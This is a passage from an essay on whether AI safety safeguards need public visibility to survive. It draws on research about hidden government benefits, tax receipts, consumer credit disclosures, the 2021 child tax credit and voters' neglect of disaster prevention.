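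A safeguard can also be won in public and then operate out of sight. For example, campaigners could spend a year in the newspapers winning a law on incident reporting, only for every report to go into a confidential file. So a government can follow Leicht's advice about drafting and still heed Mettler's warning about hidden programmes, by negotiating a testing rule in private and then making sure that people hear about the tests.

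### Findings that could help an attacker

Security is the best reason to keep part of a safeguard hidden once it is in place. If testers find a prompt that gets a model to write working ransomware and publish it before the developer has blocked it, they give criminals a method. Criminals could also use a ranking of models by skill at breaking into networks to choose one. In chemistry and biology, even the answers to the test questions can be dangerous. In voluntary schemes, a company that expects testers to announce every fault may also stop sharing its models.

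People who work in computer security have faced a version of this problem for years. They usually handle it through coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the maker a fixed time to repair it, often 90 days, and then publishes. AI testers could do the same for models that run on a developer's own servers, since the developer can change those at any time. This would work less well for models whose developers have released the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded, and an attack that works on them today will probably work next year.

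Even if secrecy helps some safeguards last longer, testers could safely publish quite a lot. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that officials tested a certain model in March for hacking and biological weapons risks, and that the developer changed something as a result. But if an institute announces only its clean results, attackers can infer from its silence which models may have weaknesses. Publishing the same few facts about every model on a fixed timetable would largely avoid this. The security case therefore supports withholding attack methods, dangerous answers and some comparisons between models. It gives much less support to a blanket policy such as CAISI's halt to publishing its assessments, unless officials can explain why a shortened version would also be dangerous.

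### What officials agree quietly they can undo quietly

Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI rejects the idea that advocates need to be discreet even at the start. People advised his group to concentrate on current issues instead of superintelligence. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, replies that in little more than a year it had briefed over 150 British lawmakers, of whom 112 supported its campaign on binding regulation and the risk of extinction. That is reasonable evidence that politicians will listen to a blunt message. It's less clear how much their support has achieved, since AISI still cannot make a company hand over a model. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces the habit of discretion to an old fear that public attention might set off a race to build superintelligence. Several companies are now openly trying to build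 it, so staying quiet would do less to prevent such a race.

Segerie himself doesn't think quiet work is enough. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, also from 2026, he argues that an extra hour of effort does more good in advocacy than in research. He points out that in 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission as civil society did. If influence in quiet politics comes from access, as Culpepper's work implies, that ratio puts civil society at a serious disadvantage. Leicht would answer that the pro-regulation side has money, good ideas and allies in Washington, unlike tiny charities fighting the tobacco industry. He may be right about Washington, but he would need to show that the same is true in other capitals.

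Leicht raises a democratic objection to his own proposal, and says it keeps him up at night. The proposal would delay the public's say on one of the most important subjects in politics. He replies that elected representatives are entitled to try to find a solution during their term, after which voters can judge them on their record. But voters can't see much of that record if a government has classified its test results and withheld the testing framework. Leicht's defence of private negotiation therefore seems to commit him to supporting fairly public safeguards afterwards, though he does not say so.

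Durability is the hardest problem for advocates of quiet safeguards, and Segerie concedes much of it. Access to ministers depends on who is in the cabinet, and most of it probably disappears on election day, while legislatures and public pressure are slower but last longer. He also warns that officials who adopted a recommendation without understanding the reason for it will not be able to defend it once it becomes inconvenient. A minister can set up a voluntary testing scheme with very little publicity, and the next minister can close it just as quietly. Lobbyists remain after an election, which protects the mortgage deduction because its lobbyists want to keep it, but AI developers' lobbyists could easily be a threat to a testing scheme.

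### Evidence that would decide between them

Each side's view implies things that someone could check.

| What to compare | If obscurity protects safeguards | If obscurity leaves them exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known and little-known safeguards after a change of government | Officials attack the well-known ones first | Officials cut the little-known ones and meet hardly any protest |
| Opinion on a safeguard before and after heavy news coverage | Support splits along party lines | Support stays broad, and some people act on it |
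| Rules that legislators wrote with and without public attention | The quiet rules are more precise and just as strict | The quiet rules leave more to the developers' choice |

The first comparison is the most useful and the easiest to get wrong, because well-known safeguards are often more demanding, and a new government may attack them for their content rather than their fame. A fairer comparison would be between two activities of the same institute under the same hostile minister, one with published results and one without. Researchers would also have to list the safeguards that existed before the election and trace what happened to each. If they started from news reports, they would miss the defeats that went unreported, as Patashnik's newspaper count must.

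## Surveys and experiments on whether people notice and value government help

Most evidence on whether people notice government help, and whether noticing it makes them more loyal to it, comes from research on welfare and tax policy. Much of that research builds on Mettler's 2008 survey of 1,400 Americans.

### Who said they had never used a programme

Interviewers spoke to a random national sample of 1,000 people, plus 200 extra people aged 18 to 34 and 200 extra from households with incomes below $35,000. They first asked whether respondents had "ever used a government social program, or not". Forty-three per cent said yes and 57 per cent said no. Later they asked about 21 federal programmes by name, from food stamps to tax-favoured college savings accounts. Only 4 per cent of respondents had used none of them.

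According to Mettler and Koch, interviewers asked the general question only once, and the 96 per cent are the people who had used at least one programme on the list. A homeowner who agreed that she had claimed the mortgage deduction might still have denied that it was a government social programme. Writers often retell the result as a mass change of mind. In the Washington Monthly version, interviewers read out the list and then asked the original question again, and 96 per cent of people now said yes.

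The people who said no had used somewhat fewer of the programmes, 3.8 on average against 5.3 among those who said yes. The bigger difference was in how the help reached them. Of those who said no, 35 per cent had used only benefits that come through the tax code or a private organisation, compared with 7 per cent of those who said yes.

Good Authority's *The invisible American welfare state* (2011) reproduced Mettler's breakdown by programme. The table gives a selection, rounded to the nearest whole number.

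| Programme | How the help arrives | Users who said they had never used a government social programme |
|---|---|---|
| College savings accounts | Tax relief on the savings | 64% |
| Mortgage interest deduction | A lower tax bill | 60% |
| Student loans | A loan that government subsidises or guarantees | 53% |
| Earned Income Tax Credit, for low-paid workers | A tax credit | 47% |
| Social Security pensions | A monthly payment | 44% |
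| Unemployment insurance | A regular payment while out of work | 43% |
| Medicare, for older people | Health insurance | 40% |
| Medicaid, for people on low incomes | Health insurance | 28% |
| Subsidised housing | A cheaper home | 27% |
| Food stamps | Help with the cost of groceries | 25% |

The Social Security figure is awkward for the theory, because few pensioners are likely to doubt that the government pays them. Mettler and Koch explain that Franklin Roosevelt's administration deliberately made the scheme look like private insurance, with contributions taken from wages and pensions tied to past earnings. They think this helped it to last. Social Security is one of the best-defended programmes in American politics, yet nearly half its recipients do not count it as a government social programme, so people can evidently defend a benefit fiercely without describing it that way.

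### The trouble with the phrase

Mettler and Koch suspected that some pensioners who said they had never used a "government social programme" knew where their money came from but disliked the label. They describe how conservative politicians attacked social programmes from the 1980s onwards, especially those for the poor, and thought the phrase might now suggest people who did not deserve help.

A comparison of people who had used similar programmes but held different views showed that the phrase put some people off. An extreme conservative had a 31 per cent predicted chance of saying yes, and an extreme liberal 54 per cent. Someone with a very unfavourable view of welfare had about a 35 per cent chance, against 48 per cent for someone with a very favourable one. Political knowledge mattered about as much as ideology. People who got one of four factual questions about politics right had about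 a 30 per cent chance of saying yes, and those who got all four right had a chance above 50 per cent.

Even after allowing for these differences, Mettler and Koch found that people who had used more direct programmes were more likely to say yes, and people who had used more hidden ones were less likely to. Whatever leads people to use a certain kind of programme might also shape how they answer, so Mettler and Koch used income and other characteristics to predict how many programmes of each kind a person would have used, and then related the predictions to the answers. This works only if income affects the answer solely through the programmes people use. That is a strong assumption, since a well-paid person might object to the phrase "government social program" whatever benefits they had received.

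Better statistics would not solve another problem. If the phrase means welfare to most Americans, food stamp users will tend to say yes and homeowners will tend to say no, which is also what Mettler's theory predicts, for a different reason. Mettler and Koch point to two benefits for people on lower incomes that might help tell the explanations apart: the Earned Income Tax Credit, which comes through the tax system, and Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. Users of both were much more likely to say no than users of food stamps, which suggests that the way a benefit is delivered matters. But Americans may not think of a scholarship or a tax credit for working people as welfare either. And 43 per cent of people who had drawn unemployment insurance said no, although they had to claim it from a government office.

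The percentages could also be too low. Interviewers asked about any programme at all, so a homeowner who had once been on unemployment insurance could say yes without thinking of the mortgage deduction as government help. The true share of homeowners who miss government's part in the deduction could therefore be higher or lower than the reported 60 per cent.

Mettler and Koch called for experiments with different wording. In the simplest version, interviewers would ask half of a sample about "government social programs" and the other half whether government had ever helped them buy a home or pay for college. If the gap between homeowners and food stamp users were much smaller in the second group, the phrase "government social programs" would explain much of the original result.

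One pattern in the 2008 survey does not depend on the phrase. According to the Los Angeles Times (2011), people who had used visible programmes such as unemployment benefits were significantly more likely than users of hidden ones to say they paid their fair share of taxes. People may resent taxes less when they can see what they get. The difference could also reflect income, because people who benefit from hidden programmes tend to earn more and may feel overtaxed for that reason.

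Public surveys about AI safeguards will face a similar problem. If they ask whether people support "AI regulation", the answers will reflect feelings about regulation in general. It would be more useful to ask whether anyone outside the company checks a new model before its release, and if so who. The answers would show whether people know that the safeguard exists and that government is behind it.

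### Seeing a programme and liking government

Even if most of the denials reflected ignorance of government's role, they would matter politically only if people who recognise that role support government programmes more. Mettler and Koch tested this with three policy questions. People who said they had used a government social programme were more likely to prefer government health insurance to private insurance, to want government to guarantee health cover even if taxes rose, and to oppose privatising Social Security. When Mettler and Koch controlled for ideology and party, the link with guaranteed cover was no longer significant, and the other two were weaker. Conservatives were less willing to say they had used a programme, so the remaining links may partly reflect the effect of people's politics on their answers.

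Mettler studied the question again for her 2018 book, *The Government-Citizen Disconnect*. She told Thomhave, in an interview for The American Prospect, that she had expected the design of policies to make a big difference to how people saw government, and that the results surprised her. Using hidden programmes had no effect on people's attitudes, as she had predicted, but using visible ones affected only a couple of the attitudes she measured. People who had used more visible programmes were more likely to feel that government had helped them in hard times or given them opportunities. People's opinions of welfare were the most consistent influence she found. Some of those she interviewed were struggling but earned slightly too much to qualify for help, and believed that government was favouring somebody else.

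This serious qualification comes from the theory's leading advocate. A person can feel grateful for a particular programme without thinking any better of government. This narrower gratitude might be enough for AI safeguards, since a testing institute needs people to value its work but doesn't need them to trust the state as a whole. But the public would still need some experience to be grateful for, and testing provides hardly any.

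Gratitude doesn't automatically lead to political activity either, and the Americans who appreciate government most are often the least active. Mettler found that people who had used many visible programmes were less likely to vote or otherwise take part in politics than people who had used more of the hidden ones. She attributes this to income and education, because hidden benefits favour richer and better-educated people, who are more likely to take part.

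How much of government people see also differs between groups, and those who see a lot of it do not necessarily approve of it. *Submerged for Some?* (2020), which combines interviews with quantitative analysis, traces a racial split in government's visibility to five trends in public policy. Research on racial politics has long described the American state as highly visible in the lives of people of colour, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that government is becoming less visible to everyone.

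Comparisons between countries also suggest that visibility does more to help people judge government than to make them like it. Democratic Audit's *Voters in countries with high-visibility welfare states are more ideologically consistent* reports that people's votes match their ideology more closely where the welfare state is highly visible. Voters can use what they see of government whether they want a smaller state or a larger one. If AI testing became equally visible, people who think regulation holds back the economy would also know more clearly what to vote against.

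### Letters that taught people a little

Experiments can separate the effect of noticing government from the effects of income and politics more easily than surveys of people who have already used programmes, because researchers randomly choose who gets the information. The British tax summary was probably the largest real-world attempt to make government spending visible, and researchers studied it while the tax authority was introducing it.

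In 2014 Britain's tax authority, Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs, prepared to post about 16 million taxpayers a personal statement of how much tax they had paid and what government had spent it on. Someone who had paid £1,000 would see, for instance, that about £200 had gone on health. Barnes, Feller and colleagues (2014) noted in *Information and Preferences Over Redistributive Policy* that British and American politicians liked the idea for opposite reasons. British Conservatives had championed it, and an anti-tax campaign group endorsed it. In the United States, where the White House had put a similar receipt on its website in 2011, Democrats thought that voters who saw what they were getting would want to keep it.

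Barnes and colleagues worked with the tax authority and the polling company YouGov, and reported the results in Good Authority's *What do your taxes pay for?*. They surveyed a nationally representative panel before and after the letters went out. They reminded a random half of the panel to look out for the letter and gave them an extra incentive to read it closely. Then they asked everyone how much government spent on overseas aid, defence, health, and welfare and pensions, and counted an answer as correct if it was within ten points of the true figure.

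People who received the reminder got an average of 1.2 of the four answers right, compared with 1.1 for the others, or about one extra correct answer for every ten reminders. Barnes and colleagues reported this as a rise in knowledge of roughly 10 per cent and were confident it was not due to chance. They found no sign that people's political views had moved left or right.

Everyone was due to get a letter and nobody could opt out, so the comparison measures the effect of a reminder to read it and understates what the letters taught people. Knowledge also rose among people who got no reminder, though the researchers couldn't say why. Still, the modest result is probably realistic, because a government that posts information to the public can't make people read it. The letters did not produce a big increase in knowledge, so it remains unclear whether one would change opinions.

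An earlier American experiment had a similar result. In a YouGov survey, the political scientist John Sides showed some respondents a tax receipt and asked everyone how to reduce the deficit. Only 28 per cent supported cutting Medicare and 34 per cent supported cutting Medicaid, and seeing the receipt made no difference to either figure. Two advocates of the receipt, David Kendall and Ethan Porter, who later worked on the British study, had predicted that people would see in it whatever was on their minds, as they do in a Rorschach inkblot test.

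How officials divide spending into categories can matter more than whether they publish it. The British summary grouped very different kinds of payment under "welfare". According to the University of Sheffield, health became the largest item when the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research organisation, split up that category in its own version. A tax campaigner produced another version with 25 categories. Stanley and Hartman (2017) varied the categories in an experiment with 1,932 people, reported in *Tax Preferences, Fiscal Transparency, and the Meaning of Welfare*. They concluded that the summaries might damage support for public spending if they made redistribution look unfair.

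*Can Information Decrease Political Polarization?* reports an experiment in which the American taxpayer receipt narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives in some contexts. The receipt experiments together found better knowledge, no change in opinion, possible damage and some narrowing of political differences, so it is hard to predict what any particular publicity campaign would do.

An annual statement about AI safety would have the same problems. Most recipients would probably not read it, and those who did might remember one figure. If that figure were the number of serious incidents, people might conclude that the safeguards were failing, even if the number had risen because companies had become better at reporting. If it were the number of faults that developers fixed before release, the same institute would look better.

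### Approval depends on who gains

Short descriptions of a policy can change opinions much more than the tax summary did, at least for a few minutes. Mettler's blog post *Revealing the Submerged State* describes an online experiment she ran in 2008 with the political scientist Matt Guardino. They asked people what they thought of three tax breaks, distracted them with questions about sport and entertainment, gave them some information, and then asked for their opinions again.

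The researchers split a nationally representative sample of 526 adults into three groups. One group read two sentences explaining how each tax break works. Another read the same sentences, plus a short text and a graph showing that people with high incomes get most of the money. The third group read the description first and the facts about who gains later, so the researchers could check that those facts caused any change.

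Average support for the mortgage deduction (on a scale from 0 for strong opposition to 4 for strong support) rose by 0.26 points among people who read only the description and fell by 0.72 points among people who also learned who gains. Opposition among low-income people who saw both kinds of information rose from 7 per cent to 58 per cent, while the views of high-income people did not change significantly. Support for the Earned Income Tax Credit rose when people learned that most of it goes to low earners. It rose among high earners too, so people were probably judging fairness as well as their own interests.

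Part of the rise after the plain description may come from people who had no opinion at first. The researchers placed "don't know" in the middle of the scale, and Mettler reports that many people who gave that answer took a position once they had some information. This is still a real effect, because people with no opinion about a policy are unlikely to defend it, but it is different from persuading opponents.

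The experiment gave information a much better chance of changing opinions than politics usually does. Participants heard no opposing argument, and they answered the second question soon after the first, so they may have guessed that the researchers expected them to react. Mettler thinks regular communication would have lasting effects, but a single session could not test this. When other researchers described the deduction as regressive, support for it remained high, so the size of the fall in Mettler and Guardino's experiment may be partly due to the graph or to asking the same people twice.

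If the pattern holds for AI safeguards, telling people plainly what testers do would make them somewhat more favourable, but details about how the arrangement works could easily outweigh that effect. Someone might approve of British officials checking new models for hacking ability, then disapprove on learning that the companies can refuse. An institute that wants public support may need to fix the feature people would object to before it publicises the rest.

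Some people also like a policy more when government's part in it is harder to see. In *Perceptions of Taxing and Spending*, Clarke and Fox (2015) ran a survey experiment across many policy areas, in which some people considered a tax credit and others a cheque or cash for the same purpose. People strongly preferred the tax credits, even when the proposals were economically identical, and thought the credits cost less. The same preference appeared in later experiments on child nutrition and job training proposals.

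This is evidence against the idea that making a policy more visible will increase support for it. Part of the appeal of a hidden benefit may be that it doesn't look like government spending. The implications for AI are less clear, because testing is a service that costs taxpayers little, and people may well want a public body to check a private company's product. A survey experiment could test this by describing the same test to everyone and varying whether a government institute, a private auditor or the developer carried it out.

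### Photographs of finished repairs

Few experiments measure whether seeing government at work changes what people do. The best example comes from Boston, where residents can use a phone app to report potholes, graffiti and broken playground equipment. From September 2014, some users received photographs of city workers dealing with the problem they had reported. *Surfacing the Submerged State* (Buell, Porter and Norton, 2021) used the app's records to compare these users with those who received no photographs. Over the 13 months after the photographs began, users who received them submitted 60 per cent more requests, in 38 per cent more categories. The increase remained significant for 11 months. It was largest among people whose earlier requests the city had handled at least moderately well.

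Those effects are large, and they concern what people did, which makes them more valuable than questionnaire answers. But the researchers relied on a change to the app instead of assigning photographs at random, so the two groups of users may have differed in other ways. Reporting another pothole also takes a minute and may get the pothole filled. Writing to a councillor when the mayor proposes to cut the road budget is a bigger step, and the study did not measure anything like that.

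In a second study, Buell and colleagues showed people from the Boston area a website that displayed residents' requests and the city's efforts to deal with them. Visitors became 14 per cent more trusting of government and 12 per cent more supportive of it. Another version of the site also showed the growing backlog of unresolved requests. People who saw the backlog were no more and no less trusting than people who had seen no information about the city's work. An earlier draft with the same title (Buell, Porter and Norton, 2017) reports 125 participants across three versions of the site, or about 40 for each. With so few people, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust. The results suggest at least that admitting to unfinished work can cancel the benefit of showing what government has done.

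The draft also includes an experiment more relevant to regulation. Buell and colleagues paid 554 Americans 75 cents each to watch one of two five-minute videos, assigned at random. One was an extract from the computer game Myst. The other was an animation about an imaginary place called Anytown, which grows from an empty field into a city while a narrator explains what government contributes at each stage. Besides providing roads and schools, Anytown's government makes businesses adopt cleaner practices when the air gets polluted and orders restaurant inspections. People who watched Anytown trusted government more, thought it wasted less, and were more willing to pay higher taxes.

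People can learn to value safeguards whose benefits they never experience directly, at least when a film connects the rule to the result. In Anytown, viewers watch the pollution clear after the rule comes in. The film is also, in effect, an advertisement for government in which policies always work and nobody complains about the cost. Because viewers saw pipes, parks and a fire station as well as inspections, there is no way to tell how much the regulation contributed to the study's result.

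In the published article, Buell and colleagues attribute the effects of showing government's work to two beliefs, that government is making an effort and that contacting it makes a difference. AI testing could encourage the first belief fairly easily. An institute could report how many staff spent how many weeks trying to get a model to misbehave, without revealing the prompts that succeeded. The second belief would be harder to encourage because it depends on people making requests, and residents don't ask for a model to be tested the way they ask for a streetlight to be repaired.

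Incident reporting offers more scope for people to notice government help, if members of the public can send in reports themselves. A parent who reported that a chatbot had given her son dangerous advice could later receive a message saying that officials had raised it with the developer and explaining what had changed. She would then know that government ran the system and had acted on her report. If she heard nothing, she might well conclude that reporting was pointless. When reports pass only between companies and officials, no member of the public gets such a message, even if officials handle the reports well.

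### Borrowers who blame the lender

SoRelle, whose criticism of Patashnik's definition of backlash appears earlier, has studied the rules that protect Americans who borrow money. These rules are a closer comparison for the regulation of a private company's product than potholes or pensions. Since the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, federal law has relied heavily on disclosure. A lender must tell the borrower in a standard form what a loan will cost, and the borrower then decides whether to take it.

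SoRelle argues that this design teaches people to see credit as a private matter between themselves and the lender. The disclosure arrives on the lender's paperwork, so borrowers have little reason to think of the law behind it. If a loan goes wrong, they tend to blame the lender or themselves. They complain to the lender and seldom think of asking a member of Congress for stricter rules. Consumer groups have therefore struggled to turn the frustrations of millions of borrowers into political pressure.

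Borrowers notice when they can't repay a loan, an outcome that is noticeable under any theory of policy feedback, but they don't trace the problem to government. Similarly, someone who gets harmful advice from a chatbot will probably complain to the developer or post a screenshot, and may never wonder whether an official had tested the model. More incidents would not by themselves produce public demand for testing.

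System cards have the same problem as loan disclosures. A law requiring more of them could make companies more careful and give journalists something to examine. But by SoRelle's argument, it would do little to persuade ordinary users that AI safety is an issue to raise with politicians.

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, after a financial crisis, even though borrowers had not demanded it. The law professor Elizabeth Warren had proposed the idea a few years earlier, and professional advocates did most of the campaigning. This supports the view that experts can win a safeguard without a mass movement, though borrowers who did not demand the agency might not notice if a later government weakened it.

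### The monthly payment that lapsed

The expansion of the American child tax credit in 2021 was highly visible but did not last, which suggests that visibility alone is not enough to preserve a benefit. The credit normally lowers a family's annual tax bill. In March 2021 Congress increased it for one year, and from July to December the tax authority paid half of it in advance, in monthly instalments of up to $300 a child. The money usually went straight into parents' bank accounts, so they were likely to notice it and unlikely to think it came from their employer.

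The House passed a bill that would have extended the payments, but Senate Democrats needed all their votes and Joe Manchin of West Virginia refused to support it. The last monthly payment went out in December, and no large public backlash followed. The ordinary annual credit, which is much harder to notice, continued, and Congress raised it in 2025.

One explanation is that six months was too short for most parents to rearrange their lives around the monthly payment, whereas people had decades to plan their retirement around Social Security. The families who gained most were also poor, and poorer people vote less, which matches what Mettler found about users of visible programmes. Some parents may also have seen the payments as temporary pandemic relief.

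The expiry date probably mattered at least as much. The larger credit would end unless Congress acted, so its opponents only had to wait, and one reluctant senator was enough to block an extension. If the monthly payments had been permanent, like the mortgage deduction, opponents would have had to vote to take money away from tens of millions of families, and parents could have traced the loss to those votes.

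An AI safeguard set up as a pilot, or a testing programme with a fixed term, ends unless legislators renew it. Publishing the results would help supporters argue for renewal, but opponents could still end them by doing nothing. A duty on companies that stays in force until repealed would be easier to defend, even if hardly anyone had heard of it.

In a 2018 interview with the political science blog The Monkey Cage, Mettler said she had grown sceptical about how much political messaging does for people who already feel disconnected from government. She put more weight on organisations that are part of people's everyday lives and can explain how the programmes they use depend on elections. Labour unions once did this for about a quarter of Americans, she told Thomhave, and AARP, the main organisation for older Americans, still does it for Social Security and Medicare by telling people what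 they stand to lose. In December 2021, parents had no organisation of that size to tell them that their January payment depended on a Senate vote.

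## Whether voters reward governments for preventing harm

Parents who lost the monthly child payment could see the gap in their January bank statements, and an accountant could show a homeowner how much the mortgage deduction saved her last year. But when an accident is prevented, no one can identify the people who were spared. Even testers who knew they had closed a route into a hospital's network could not say which patients they had protected.

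Officials who want credit for prevention have to persuade people of what would have happened without it. Political scientists have mostly used natural disasters to study whether voters give that credit. Governments can spend money on preparing for disasters or on relief afterwards, and public accounts show how much went to each.

### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 US counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief spending after a disaster, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness spending beforehand, such as flood defences and emergency training. They compared each county with its own record in other elections and controlled for the national mood each year, the damage the county had suffered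 and its previous vote.

When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person over the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. On this estimate, roughly $27,000 of relief bought one extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Noisy data can't fully explain that, because the margin of error allows for an effect at most about a seventh as large as relief's.

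Only relief that went directly to individuals won votes for the president's party. Collective relief, such as clearing debris, did not, so voters seem to have rewarded money that they or their neighbours received. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the study can't show whether people would reward preparedness spending that did, such as grants for storm shutters.

Healy and Malhotra also tested other explanations. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no more votes than others, which suggests that voters weren't simply crediting whichever president started a project. Money spent in the final year had about the same effect as money spent over three years, so voters weren't just rewarding recent spending either. Larger preparedness projects won no more votes than small ones. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so voters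 may never have heard about the projects.

Neglecting preparedness was expensive. Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year, while the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated what preparedness saved by relating the damage in each county to earlier spending there. They found that a 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so an extra $6.7 million of spending saved roughly $49 million, or $7.37 per dollar. Flood defences keep working after one cycle, so the total saving is about $15 per dollar, after allowing for 4 per cent annual interest and 6 per cent annual wear.

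People often repeat the $15 figure without mentioning its uncertainty. The published margin of error implies that the $7.37 saved per dollar spent could be as low as about $1.60 or as high as $13. It is also an average over past projects, and Healy and Malhotra warn that the next project would probably save less, because governments tend to do the most urgent work first. Even so, the low end is more than the dollar spent.

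Voters do sometimes pay for prevention, especially after a catastrophe. Experts had long warned about flooding in California's Central Valley. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 64 per cent of California voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood defences, with majorities even in places that would get little of the money. In New Orleans itself, concern faded quickly. In late 2006, 30 per cent of residents put flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed and some repairs had been made in between, but the drop is still very large.

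Healy and Malhotra found one programme that may have won votes without a catastrophe. In the late 1990s, the federal emergency agency's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to plan their own defences with local businesses. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote was 1.9 per cent more favourable in counties with grants than elsewhere. This is only suggestive, because the communities may have differed in other ways. Even if people in the 57 communities valued the programme, there were too few of them to stop the Bush administration from cancelling it in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle whose damage the programme was credited with limiting.

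### Why a sensible voter might hold back

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic because they seem interested in the cure but not in prevention. Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019) offers a possible explanation that doesn't assume voters are foolish. In their mathematical model of elections, voters are fully rational but can't observe what motivates a politician. These voters know that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

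An invented example, much simpler than the actual model, shows how this could happen. Suppose one mayor in five is corrupt, and a corrupt mayor proposes an expensive sea wall nine times in ten because a friend owns the building firm. An honest mayor proposes one only when the town needs it, which is four times in ten. A voter who hears the proposal should raise her estimate of the chance that the mayor is corrupt from 20 to 36 per cent. An unknown challenger still has a 20 per cent chance of being corrupt, so she has reason to vote for the challenger.

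Honest mayors can anticipate this. If they respond by proposing a wall only in the most desperate tenth of cases, the next proposal has a 69 per cent chance of being corrupt. The town ends up without a wall it may need, even though nobody in it is ignorant or short-sighted.

A model can show that such distrust would be rational, but not that real people reason this way. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024), in *Climate Games*, describe an experiment that comes closer to testing this. Four citizens each started with 135 tokens, worth real money, and faced a simulated flood that would wipe out whatever they had left. They could prevent it by paying for a levee, which might cost 80, 160, 240, 320 or 400 tokens. Only a fifth player, the leader, knew the true cost. The leader had 75 tokens, which the flood would also destroy, and sent the citizens a message stating the cost, but could lie.

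In one version, the leader had nothing to gain by lying. In the other, the leader kept a quarter of anything the citizens paid above the true cost. If the levee cost 80 tokens and the citizens believed a leader who said it cost 400, each would pay 100 instead of 20. The leader would collect 80 tokens on top of the original 75.

*Who Do You Trust?* (2023), the journal article on the experiment, reports that citizens trusted the leader less and contributed less when the leader could profit from exaggeration. The sums were small, at most $1.35 for people who played online and $27 for students in the laboratory, and the rules spelled out how the leader could gain. Voters seldom get such a clear account of a politician's incentives, so the experiment shows that people can reason as Gailmard and Patty suggest, but not how often they do.

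Selfishness doesn't seem to hold people back. In Andrews, Delton and Kline (2021), *Is a Rational Politics of Disaster Possible?*, players gave up money to protect others from a simulated disaster and paid for information on how best to help. The obstacle in the levee game was doubt about whether the money would do what the leader said it would. In UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* (2022), Andrews suggests that governments could reduce this doubt by committing the money to a definite plan before asking for it.

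### What people say when they know about the spending

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, challenge the assumption that voters don't want prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69 per cent said prevention should come first and 20 per cent said relief should. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

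They then asked people to imagine a governor running for re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending on prevention gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as spending on relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points with prevention and by 1.5 with relief.

People may give surveys the answer that sounds responsible, so the researchers asked what came to mind about disaster spending before they mentioned prevention. Thirty per cent brought up prevention and 33 per cent relief, so the questions had not simply planted the idea. The researchers also found 11 referendums between 1990 and 2022 in which state legislatures asked voters to approve measures purely for disaster preparedness. Voters passed nine of them, or 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent of legislative referendums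 in general. One more defeat would have put the preparedness measures slightly below that average. The referendums are good evidence that voters aren't hostile to prevention, but weak evidence that they prefer it.

These results are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's. The survey told people what the governor had done, while few voters in the county study probably knew what Washington spent on their local flood defences. Gilens and colleagues think scarce publicity is a likely explanation, and cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. Politicians who make that mistake have little reason to advertise prevention. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) tells officials to feel "emboldened".

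Publicity might not be enough, though. The survey defined prevention as government spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which more or less assumes that the spending works. *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness?* (Hartmann, 2023), a study of rural Malawi, proposes that voters value effective preparedness as much as effective relief but expect preparedness to be less effective. Voters with that doubt would learn little from an announcement that a government had spent more, because they would need evidence that the spending had prevented something.

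### Why a quiet record proves so little

Evidence that prevention works is hard to get. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI testing costs a country £20 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a £10 billion loss from 3 per cent to 2 per cent. The expected loss falls from £300 million a year to £200 million, so on average testing saves five times what it costs. But the loss is unlikely in any given year even without testing, so a year without one is little evidence that testing worked.

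In most years no loss occurs, with or without testing. The chance of a decade with no loss is about 74 per cent without testing and 82 per cent with it. A voter might start out thinking it equally likely that testing works as claimed and that it does nothing. After a decade with no loss, she should be only about 53 per cent confident that it works.

A single loss would reduce her confidence from 50 to 40 per cent, and restoring it would take about 40 years without another loss. She would be reasoning correctly, even though the testing was working as promised.

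To be reasonably sure of the difference, a researcher would have to compare many years with testing and many years without it. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference that isn't real, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that is. Together, these standards require the expected gap between the two groups to be about 2.8 times its random scatter (1.96 for the first standard and 0.84 for the second). For an event with yearly probability p, the variance, a measure of scatter, is p × (1 − p). That is 0.0291 at 3 per cent and 0.0196 at 2 per cent. The number of years needed in each group is therefore:

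(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0291 + 0.0196) ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

Thirty-eight countries with testing and 38 similar countries without it would have to keep records for a century. Over that period, a researcher would expect about 76 losses with testing and 114 without it.

### The repairs that looked like a false alarm

The year 2000 computer problem shows that people can take successful prevention as proof that there was never any danger. Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems would have treated 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars, by most estimates, on finding and fixing the faulty code. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the experts had exaggerated or that consultants had frightened everyone into paying.

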